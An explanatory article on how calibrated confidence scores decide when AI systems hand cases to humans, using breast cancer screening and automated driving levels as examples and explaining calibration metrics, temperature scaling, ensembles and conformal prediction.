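# Calibrated confidence and handing control to humans in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars

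## What it means for a system to hand over a decision

Software now reads medical images and drives cars, and it sometimes makes mistakes at both. One way to limit the damage is deferral, which means passing a case, or control of a vehicle, to a human or a backup system instead of acting on the software's answer. Deferral usually relies on confidence, the probability a model gives that its answer is right. A model is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as an image, into a prediction. Radiologists, car makers and regulators have all had to work out when a machine should defer and to whom.

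### Two cases

A 67-year-old woman in Utrecht had a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, in the Dutch national screening programme. Both radiologists who read it wanted further tests, and she turned out to have an invasive cancer. Researchers later ran the same image through an AI model. The model gave a score of 40 for the probability of malignancy, below its threshold for action, so on its own it would not have called for further tests. It also estimated how uncertain that score was, and the uncertainty was high. The researchers were testing a scheme, described in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025), in which two radiologists read every exam on which the model is uncertain. Under that scheme, radiologists would still have read this woman's mammogram.

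The second case comes from a standard published by SAE International, an association of automotive engineers. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out who does what in an automated car. In this case, a fault in one of the radar sensors of a car that is driving itself stops it from reliably detecting objects in its path. The car signals the person in the driver's seat to take over, and meanwhile keeps driving, more slowly, for several seconds.

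### The chain from input to outcome

Medical diagnosis systems and self-driving cars follow the same steps. A model takes an input (an image or a radar signal) and produces a prediction (no cancer or clear road), along with some measure of confidence. A deferral rule then either lets the prediction stand or passes the case to a fallback, which is whatever takes over when the main system does not act, such as a person, a second sensor or a safe stop. The last step is the outcome. Some condition has to hold at every step for deferral to reduce harm.

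The input has to resemble the data the model learned from. Engineers call a mismatch "distribution shift". A new make of mammography machine can cause it, and so can snow for a car trained in sunshine. Shift is a problem for deferral because the same model usually produces both the prediction and the confidence, so a shift can make both unreliable at once. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* by testing their model on more than 80,000 exams from two German screening sites that had supplied none of the training data.

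The predictions need to be good on only some of the cases. Leibig and colleagues' model was less accurate overall than the average radiologist, but their scheme only needed it to do better on a subset of exams.

Confidence can be used to identify that subset only if it is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, which is not always the case. In the Dutch data, the scheme would have missed one cancer found at screening, in a 52-year-old woman. The model gave her exam a score of 30 and rated that score as certain, so no radiologist would have looked at the exam.

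The simplest deferral rule is selective prediction, in which the model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. The share it answers is its coverage, and the share it passes on is the deferral rate. Raising the threshold for answering lowers coverage and raises the deferral rate. A better rule also accounts for the human's accuracy. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes one such system, CoDoC, which learns from past cases for which it has the model's score, the clinician's reading and the correct answer. It accepts the model's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends cases in the middle range to a clinician. It sets the boundaries by comparing how accurate the model and the clinician were at each score. Researchers call this family of methods learning to defer, and it is distinguished by explicitly modelling the performance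 of the fallback, here the clinician (*The Confidence Gate Theorem*, 2026).

That matters because the fallback has to do better than the model on the cases it receives, in the time it has. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. The rule defers 200 scans, which contain 40 of the 50 mistakes. If a radiologist gets 20 of the 200 wrong, the total falls from 50 errors to 30. But scans that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. If the radiologist gets 45 of them wrong, the total rises to 55, which is more than the model would make alone. Deferring also helps less when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. If the rule picked its 200 scans at random, they would contain about 10 of the mistakes, and even a perfect radiologist could only bring the total down to 40. A person who has seen the model's answer may also be inclined to follow it even when it is wrong,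 a tendency known as automation bias.

Finally, someone has to find out the outcome to tell whether the rule works. In screening this can take years. A wrong "normal" may be discovered only when a cancer appears between two screening rounds, called an interval cancer, and the standard gap between rounds in England is three years.

### Errors, calibration and discrimination

The arithmetic above counts all errors equally, which no hospital or driver would. A false positive is a false alarm, such as a healthy woman called back for tests or a car braking for an object that is not there. A false negative is a miss, such as a cancer read as normal or a pedestrian the car does not detect. Doctors usually report the two using sensitivity, the share of diseased people a test flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. The operating point is the score at which a system changes its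 action, for example from "normal" to "call her back". Choosing it means accepting more of one kind of error to get less of the other.

The scores themselves have two further properties, calibration and discrimination, which people often confuse. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Answers given at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases, for example by placing people with a disease above healthy people.

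A model can be well calibrated but unable to rank patients by risk, or the reverse. English screening found 9.0 cancers for every 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). If those were all the cancers, a model that answered "no cancer" for every woman with 99.1% confidence would be right 99.1% of the time. It would be perfectly calibrated, but it would find no cancers, and a deferral rule couldn't use its confidence to choose which cases to hand over because that confidence would never vary. A model that gave every woman with cancer a 60% chance of having it and every healthy woman 55% would rank them perfectly, but its percentages would be badly calibrated.

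For deferral to work, the confidence score must rank the model's correct answers above its mistakes. A model can fail at this even if it separates sick from healthy patients fairly well. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found this problem in models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. The models often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for the rarer conditions, so letting them abstain could worsen performance on the remaining cases.

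### How screening programmes read a mammogram

Breast screening is a natural place to try deferral because human readers already defer difficult cases to one another. In most European programmes, two trained readers look at each mammogram, a practice called double reading. The English programme's guidance for image readers, *Breast screening*, makes it mandatory. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether the woman returns to routine screening or is called back for further tests. This decision is called arbitration, and calling her back is known as recall. In Germany, suspicion from either reader triggers a consensus conference with a head radiologist, and recall can then lead to ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging or other tests, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the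 United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

The second reader seems worth having. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimate that among 1,000 women, seven of whom have cancer, double reading finds six cancers and single reading finds five. The effect on false positives is less clear. In one analysis in the guidelines, double reading cuts them from 50 to 40 per 1,000 women, while in another, of four cohort studies, it adds about four. The accuracy studies also date from the era of film, which digital images have since replaced in most European programmes.

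Disagreement between readers is a rough signal of uncertainty here. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, examined the records of 401,682 English women whose two readers had worked independently. The readers disagreed about 6.4% of women at their first screen and 2.8% of those who had attended before, whose earlier images were available for comparison. This signal misses cancers that both readers pass as normal, which do not usually go to arbitration. According to the English guidance, an arbitrator cannot raise sensitivity and can only reduce unnecessary recalls. Of 1,279 women at a first screen who had a cancer diagnosis by the end of the next round, both readers had passed 461 as normal. Although some of those cancers were probably not yet visible, these cases are the human counterpart of a model that is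 confident and wrong, and they are the standard against which an AI system has to compete.

### Who must act in an automated car

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, in all conditions). The middle levels matter most for deferral because they differ in who has to act when the system cannot handle a situation. Each system at these levels has an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for.

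| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and step in whenever necessary | The driver, immediately |
| 3 (conditional) | Does all the driving within its design domain | Stay ready to respond to a request, without having to supervise | The driver, while the system keeps driving for at least several seconds |
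| 4 (high) | Does all the driving within its design domain, and handles its own failures | Nothing; the person is a passenger | The system, by bringing the car to a safe stop |

The US road safety regulator puts level 4 more briefly in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*: "system drives, you ride."

A level 2 system may give no handover signal because it cannot recognise every event, so the driver has to keep watching. A level 3 system issues a takeover request, which SAE calls a request to intervene and UN rules call a transition demand. If a level 4 car cannot continue and nobody takes over, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic action such as slowing and stopping. It may also have remote assistance, in which staff away from the vehicle respond to its requests for information or suggest a path.

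The SAE standard ties the takeover request to two events, a system failure and the approach of the design domain's limits. It does not include low confidence. A car could be on an approved road in good weather, with a working camera, when its model rates a dark shape as 55% likely to be a shadow and 45% likely to be a person. Nothing has failed and the car is within its design domain, so the standard gives no reason for a takeover request unless the maker has written that kind of doubt into the system's limits.

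Some carmakers are moving away from level 3, the only level that depends on a driver who has stopped watching the road to start again. The manufacturer is liable from level 3 upwards. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping its level 3 system from this year's 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz now favours a more capable level 2 system and plans to move from that to level 4 some time after 2030, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. The companies cite weak demand and limited usefulness, rather than failed handovers.

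### Weeks against seconds

The largest difference between the two settings is time. In Northern Ireland, 99.0% of women with a normal mammogram had their result within two weeks, and 98.7% of those who needed more tests were offered an appointment within three weeks of the scan, according to the Northern Ireland Breast Screening Programme's *BSP Annual Report 2023 24* (2026). That leaves ample time for a second or third reader. The image doesn't change in the meantime, so a later reader can see everything that was available to the model.

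A car at 95 km/h, the top speed of Mercedes's level 3 system in Germany, covers about 130 metres during a five-second warning. The scene keeps changing over that distance, and the car cannot abstain, because carrying on, braking and swerving are all decisions with their own risks. Stopping is the closest to a neutral choice, but it is safe only in the right place. SAE International notes that some level 3 systems can pull onto an empty shoulder by themselves, but that a safe stop is not guaranteed where there is no shoulder. A hospital can defer a case and leave it undecided until the next morning, but a car maker has to decide in advance what the car will do while it waits for a human to take over, and what it will do if nobody does.

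### The case for calibrated confidence, and the main doubt

Calibrated confidence is attractive because it directs scarce human attention to the cases where the model is weakest. If a model is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, a hospital can choose beforehand how much error to accept on the scans it leaves to the model. Dvijotham and Cemgil report that, on historical data, combining model and clinician this way was more accurate than either alone.

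A model's worst mistakes may never reach a human, because the model may be highly confident in them. Audits of models that read brain scans, cited in *Answer or Defer?* (2026), found average confidence of 0.82 to 0.97 on wrong answers. Clinicians may also do poorly on the cases that do reach them. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians with no model.

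## How to tell whether a model's confidence can be believed

Checking a model's confidence requires running the model on cases whose correct answers are known and comparing its confidence with how often it was right. Researchers make this comparison in many ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

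P(the answer is right, given that the confidence is p) = p.

Calibration describes groups of cases. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can never match a confidence of 0.7. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten cases that each have a confidence of 0.7. If the model gets seven right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

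For yes-or-no questions, researchers often apply the definition to the probability of "yes" instead of the model's confidence in its answer. Among women to whom a model gives a 2% probability of cancer, 2% should have cancer. This version is slightly stricter because the answer-based one pools cases where the model is 98% sure of cancer with cases where it is 98% sure of no cancer, so overconfidence in one group can offset underconfidence in the other.

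Most models report confidence on a continuous scale, so few cases share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort cases into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. A reliability diagram shows each bin as a point, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Bins with few cases can fall off the diagonal by chance. For example, if a model gets 80% of 25 cases right, the standard error of that figure is 8 percentage points.

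### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores its direction, weights it by the bin's share of all cases and adds up the results. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, and its confidence takes only three values:

| Cases | Confidence | Share right | Gap | Share of all cases | Gap × share |
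|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.012 + 0.030 + 0.010 = 0.052, so the model's confidence is off by 5.2 percentage points on average. Because all three groups are overconfident, this equals the difference between the model's average confidence (0.903) and its overall accuracy (851 of 1,000 scans, or 0.851). The gap is five times as large in the two less confident groups as in the most confident one, which the average does not show.

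### The Brier score

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, does not use bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the confidence, and averages the squares over all cases. At 0.98 confidence, the squared difference is 0.96 for a wrong answer and only 0.0004 for a right one. Lower scores are better, and the model in the table scores 0.1085.

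The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability, here 0.0042, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution, here 0.0225, measures how far the accuracy of the groups (96%, 75% and 50%) spreads around the overall 85.1%. Higher is better because it means the confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. Uncertainty, here 0.851 × 0.149 = 0.1268, is the score a model would get by giving every case the same confidence of 0.851.

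Suppose the hospital corrects the model by replacing 0.98, 0.85 and 0.60 with 0.96, 0.75 and 0.50. Reliability falls to zero and the Brier score improves to 0.1043, but resolution stays at 0.0225. The percentages now match how often the model is right, but they are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The split works well here because hundreds of cases share each confidence value. As Lane points out, if every case has a different confidence, the reliability term equals the whole score. For most modern models, anyone who wants the split has to group the cases into bins again.

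### Why calibration is not ranking

The Brier score can strongly favour a model that is useless for deferral. Of the two imaginary screening models in the previous section, the first gives every woman the population's cancer rate, and the second gives 60% to women with cancer and 55% to the rest. Measured against whether each woman has cancer, the first scores 0.009 and the second 0.301 (lower is better), although the first has zero resolution. A hospital could fix the second model completely by reading 60% as "cancer" and 55% as "healthy", but relabelling can't help the first because it gives every woman the same number.

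Which property matters for deferral depends on the hospital's rule. If radiologists have time to read 10% of the scans, the model should send them the 10% with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the confidence scores matters. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibrating without changing this order leaves the model with the same cases and the same accuracy on them. In the example above, the radiologists get the same 100 scans whether the model gives those scans a confidence of 0.60 or 0.50.

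A threshold based on expected loss needs true probabilities. Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability, as Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*. Suppose the hospital sends a scan to a radiologist if the chance of a mistake is above 20%. The model's confidence on its 300 middle scans is 0.85, which implies a 15% chance of a mistake, so they stay with the model. The real chance is 25%, so 75 mistakes go unreviewed. Recalibration would send these scans to the radiologist.

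True probabilities can also matter when the model's answer is right. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, describe a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be correct, but a doctor who knew the risk was 30% might plan the patient's care quite differently.

### What a single temperature can and cannot change

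The most common recalibration method, temperature scaling, divides a model's raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With a yes-or-no output, it cannot change the order of the cases. A hospital that defers the least confident 10% of scans would therefore pass on the same ones at any temperature, but one that defers every scan below a fixed confidence might not. If the raw score is z, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)). The confidence in whichever answer the model gives is therefore

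1 / (1 + e^(−|z|/T)).

For any positive T, the case with the larger |z| always has the higher confidence. For example, two scans with raw scores of 4 and 2 have confidences of 0.98 and 0.88 at T = 1, and 0.88 and 0.73 at T = 2. Both confidences fall, but their order stays the same. With a fixed cut-off of 0.80, though, the second scan would stay with the model at T = 1 and go to a radiologist at T = 2.

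With three or more classes, changing the temperature T can change which cases have the higher confidence, because confidence also depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability. Suppose one image has raw scores of 1, 0 and −20 for three classes, and another has 2, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the second image has the higher confidence, 0.79 against 0.73. At T = 4 the first does, 0.56 against 0.45. In practice the benefit is small. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three kinds of network that sort photographs into 100 classes. It reduced ECE for all three but left them about as bad as before at choosing which answers to withhold. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped more, because it reordered the cases.

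### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve directly measures how well a model's confidence ranks cases. To draw one, researchers sort the cases by the model's confidence, highest first, and let the model answer a growing share of them. They then plot the error rate among the answered cases, called the selective risk, against the share answered, called the coverage.

The model in the table makes 24 mistakes on its 600 most confident scans, so at 60% coverage the risk is 4.0%. At 90% coverage it makes 99 mistakes on 900 scans, a risk of 11.0%. At full coverage it makes 149 mistakes on 1,000 scans, a risk of 14.9%. A hospital that can tolerate 4% errors on the scans it leaves to the model needs people to read the other 400. If it has staff to read only 100, it must accept an 11% error rate on the 900 it leaves to the model.

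The curve's shape matters as much as its height. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives a flat line, here at 14.9%, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the error rate. If the error rate rises as coverage falls, the model is keeping its mistakes and handing over its correct answers. A perfect ranking would put all 851 correct answers first, so the error rate would be zero up to 85.1% coverage and 5.4% at 90%. Rabanser and Papernot judge a model by how far its curve is from this ideal. The ideal may be unattainable, since some images don't contain enough information for anyone to know which answers are wrong.

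Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, but that area depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence. A model that makes few mistakes will have a small area even if its confidence is useless. The curve also leaves out any mistakes the radiologists make on the deferred scans.

### Calibration within classes and patient groups

A model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group of patients. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a confidence of 0.80 and is right for 90% of the 500 at one hospital and 70% of the 500 at another. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But it makes three times as many mistakes at the second hospital, and a deferral rule based on its confidence would treat the two hospitals alike. Similarly, the models in the intensive-care study by Lechuga López and colleagues had a low average ECE but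 were poorly calibrated on individual conditions.

The usual version of ECE also checks only the probability given to the class the model rates most likely. A skin-lesion model might give 85% to a harmless mole and 10% to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The doctor's next step may depend more on whether the 10% is right. Class-wise calibration instead checks the probabilities for each class separately.

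Researchers can't check every possible group of patients, and results for small groups are noisy. With 50 patients and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. Rabanser and Papernot, drawing on work by Gollakota and colleagues, describe another way to look for hidden groups, which is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts the mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does, the errors follow a pattern that the confidence misses. If it doesn't, the first model is probably close to calibrated across the groups that the second model can detect.

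### The choice of bins, and rare diseases

ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also points out. Suppose the model in the table had been right on all 600 scans where it was most confident, making it slightly underconfident there. The ECE would still be 0.052 with three bins, but it would be 0.028 with a single bin, because the underconfidence would cancel part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

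Narrow bins have the opposite problem. Each contains few cases, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy look like miscalibration. For the same reason, a model's measured ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, so it is risky to compare two models tested on different numbers of patients. Lane describes one experiment with 5,000 cases in which the best number of bins was 14, within the 10 to 20 that most researchers use. Giving every bin the same number of cases also reduces the bias. Other methods, such as the one in *V-ECE* (2026), replace the bins with a fitted curve, but according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee an accurate estimate from a limited sample without making assumptions about the data. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of bins, the number of cases and the margin of error.

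For rare diseases, ECE can be low even when predictions are wrong by a large factor, because it measures gaps in absolute terms. Suppose a screening model gives every woman a 0.1% chance of cancer when the true rate is 0.9%. Its ECE is 0.008, far lower than that of the model in the table, but it predicts one cancer for every nine that occur. The ratio of predicted to actual cancers would reveal the problem. For screening, it makes sense to report that ratio alongside the ECE and to check calibration separately among the women with the highest scores.

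### When experts disagree about the right answer

All these measures assume that each case has one correct answer. In medicine, that answer is often the majority vote of several experts. If seven dermatologists out of ten call a lesion malignant, the label is "malignant" and doesn't record the disagreement.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show how majority-vote labels can distort calibration. They created artificial data with three clusters of cases, two clear-cut and one in which simulated experts split 70 to 30. They trained a small network on the majority votes and then applied temperature scaling. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority votes, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the full spread of opinions. The majority vote had turned every 70–30 split into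 a certainty, so recalibration raised the network's confidence on the cases where the experts disagreed, which a deferral system should usually hand over to a human.

The remedy can work with only one opinion per case. In experiments, fitting the temperature to a single randomly chosen opinion worked as well as using the full spread of opinions. However, the two medical datasets used simulated disagreement, so this still needs testing with real panels of doctors.

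What the confidence is supposed to predict also matters. If 70% of dermatologists call a lesion malignant, the lesion doesn't necessarily have a 70% chance of being cancer. A biopsy or later diagnosis is the better standard when it can settle the question. The spread of opinions is most useful when expert judgement is the only standard available.

### Measuring calibration when position matters too

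A self-driving car has to locate objects as well as identify them. Its object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence. A box can therefore have the right class but be in the wrong place. Testers usually count a box as correct if it overlaps enough with a box drawn around the object's true position. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and often require a result of at least 0.5. For three-dimensional detectors, they may instead require the centre of the detector's box to be within 2 metres of the object's true centre.

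Detection ECE, or D-ECE, applies the ordinary ECE calculation to these boxes, comparing confidence with the share of boxes that are correct. It treats a box that barely passes the test the same as a perfect one. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) proposes a stricter version that also accounts for position. If a detector draws 100 boxes at 0.9 confidence and 90 are correct, its D-ECE is zero. If those 90 boxes have an average overlap of 0.7, the stricter measure compares 0.9 with 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and gives an error of 0.27.

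Some detectors also estimate how uncertain they are about an object's position and size. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tests these estimates by checking whether the true value falls inside the detector's 90% range 90% of the time, inside its 50% range half the time, and so on. It calculates every measure separately for each class before averaging, so that common objects don't dominate the result.

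As with patients, averages can hide differences between groups of objects. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error increased towards the edges of the image and varied with the size of the box. Later processing can also change a detector's confidence. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) describes a detector whose raw output was underconfident about objects but became overconfident after the final processing steps. Testers therefore need to measure calibration on the boxes that the car's other software will receive.

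In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues criticise researchers for often measuring accuracy on one set of bounding boxes and calibration on another. When Kuzucu's team used the same set for both, the ranking of methods changed. According to *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), simple recalibration after training gave a detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) more than seven points lower than that of a detector specially designed to be well calibrated.

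The most serious gap in D-ECE is that it ignores missed objects. A detector that finds 10 of 100 pedestrians, each with 0.99 confidence, has a D-ECE of 0.01. Lane describes a correction by Conde and colleagues that counts every missed object as a false detection made with full confidence, which would raise this detector's error to about 0.90. Misses are a common failure. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that when Oksuz and colleagues tested a detector on driving images from a different dataset, most of its errors were missed objects. The correction helps engineers compare detectors before they go into a car, but on the road a missed pedestrian has no box and no confidence score, so a rule that defers when confidence is low can't respond to the miss.

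## How models produce confidence estimates

The measures in the previous section work on any confidence score, however a model produces it. Most image models compute it with the softmax, a formula that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Other methods correct those probabilities, compare the outputs of several networks, or check whether an input resembles the training data.

### The softmax, and why training can inflate it

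A network that sorts images into K classes ends with K raw scores, z₁ to z_K. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K)).

Suppose a skin-lesion model gives an image scores of 4 for "mole", 1 for "melanoma" and 0 for "wart". Raising e to each score gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each of these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The model answers "mole" with a confidence of 0.94.

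Whether 0.94 matches how often the model is right depends on training, not on the formula. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. If "mole" is correct, the loss is 0.066. Doubling all three scores would leave the answer unchanged but raise the confidence to 0.997 and cut the loss to 0.003. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, training can therefore keep reducing the loss just by raising the network's confidence. The network is then just as confident when it misclassifies new images.

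*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought this problem to wide attention. On photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a five-layer design from the 1990s. Late in training, one large network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities got worse, as measured by its loss on the same images. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, although Guo and colleagues could not show that size was the cause.

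Later findings were more mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most models were only slightly overconfident on data like their training data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. But a 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still reports that miscalibrated models are usually overconfident.

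The results on everyday photographs also didn't carry over to medicine. Hekler's team retrained four networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, were better calibrated than the two transformers, which compare patches across the whole image. This held for both older and newer designs. So a hospital can't tell from a model's age or ImageNet results whether the model's confidence is too high or too low, and has to measure this on the kind of images the hospital uses.

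### Correcting confidence with a temperature

With a temperature of T = 2, temperature scaling halves the skin-lesion model's scores from 4, 1 and 0 to 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The answer is still "mole", but its confidence falls from 0.94 to 0.74. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, which can correct an underconfident model.

To choose T, engineers run the trained network on a calibration set of labelled cases that it did not train on, and keep the value that gives the lowest loss. Guo and colleagues found that this takes a fraction of a second. The correction cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the calibration set.

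Temperature scaling also works on underconfident models. It reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks that Hekler's team tested, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet. Temperature scaling helped about as much on skin lesion images, but less on the other three medical image sets.

With a small calibration set, the correction can make a network overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the network gets every calibration case right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, where every answer has a confidence of 1. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents this, but it also stops the method from correcting an underconfident network such as ConvNeXt.

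Changing the temperature does little or nothing to the order of the cases by confidence. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a single temperature cut the ECE of language models that flag harmful content by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the same items still went to human reviewers. Finding mistakes that the original confidence scores did not reveal requires new information.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

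One source of new information is disagreement between networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed a way to use it. Engineers train several networks, often five, on the same data, starting each from different random values. They then run every new image through all of them and average the probabilities. The average gives the answer and its confidence, and the spread shows how far the networks disagree.

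The networks disagree because training can end in many different solutions. All five may classify the training images correctly but rely on different features, so they can give different answers to an image unlike those they trained on.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any one value. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times. Each run drops different values and gives slightly different probabilities, which engineers average and compare as with an ensemble.

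Dropout needs only one trained network, but its runs are variations on the same solution and tend to agree too much. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that dropout often underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar data and that ensembles generally do better. They also note that calibrating the individual networks reduces this advantage, and that adding more than five networks brings little benefit.

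### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a scan shows cancer as 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, and all five give 0.62 for another scan. Both sets average 0.62, so a deferral rule based only on the average would treat the scans alike, even though the estimates for the first scan conflict and those for the second all indicate that the image is ambiguous.

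Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy data, such as a blurred image that doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Training on more images of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has seen too few similar cases, and more training data could reduce it.

Entropy can separate the two. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", the entropy is

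H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The entropy of the five networks' average probability measures the total uncertainty. The average of their individual entropies measures the part due to noisy data, and the difference between the two is the part due to lack of knowledge.

| Five networks' probabilities | Average | Total uncertainty | From noisy data | From lack of knowledge |
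|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 0.62, 0.62, 0.62, 0.62, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can help a hospital decide what to do after the model defers. If the networks disagree, a radiologist who has read many similar scans may well know the answer. If they all give similarly uncertain predictions because the image is ambiguous, a radiologist may be just as unsure, and the patient may need a new image or a biopsy.

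The split is only an estimate, though, and Gillis and Trappenberg stress that it depends on the choice of model and inputs. Doubt that looks like noise in a single mammogram might disappear if the model also received the woman's previous one. Agreement between networks can also mislead, because networks trained on the same data can share a gap and all be wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a probability. The user chooses how often the set should contain the truth. Suppose a hospital wants its sets to contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients and has 999 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on. The procedure is:

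1. Run the model on each of the 999 cases and record a score of 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model gave the truth a low probability.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 950th, because 0.95 × (999 + 1) = 950. Suppose it is 0.88.
3. For each new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.88, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12.

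If the new patient comes from the same population as the 999, the score of that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

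Conformal prediction requires the new cases and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break that assumption. The 95% coverage rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration cases, the true rate for a particular set will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%.

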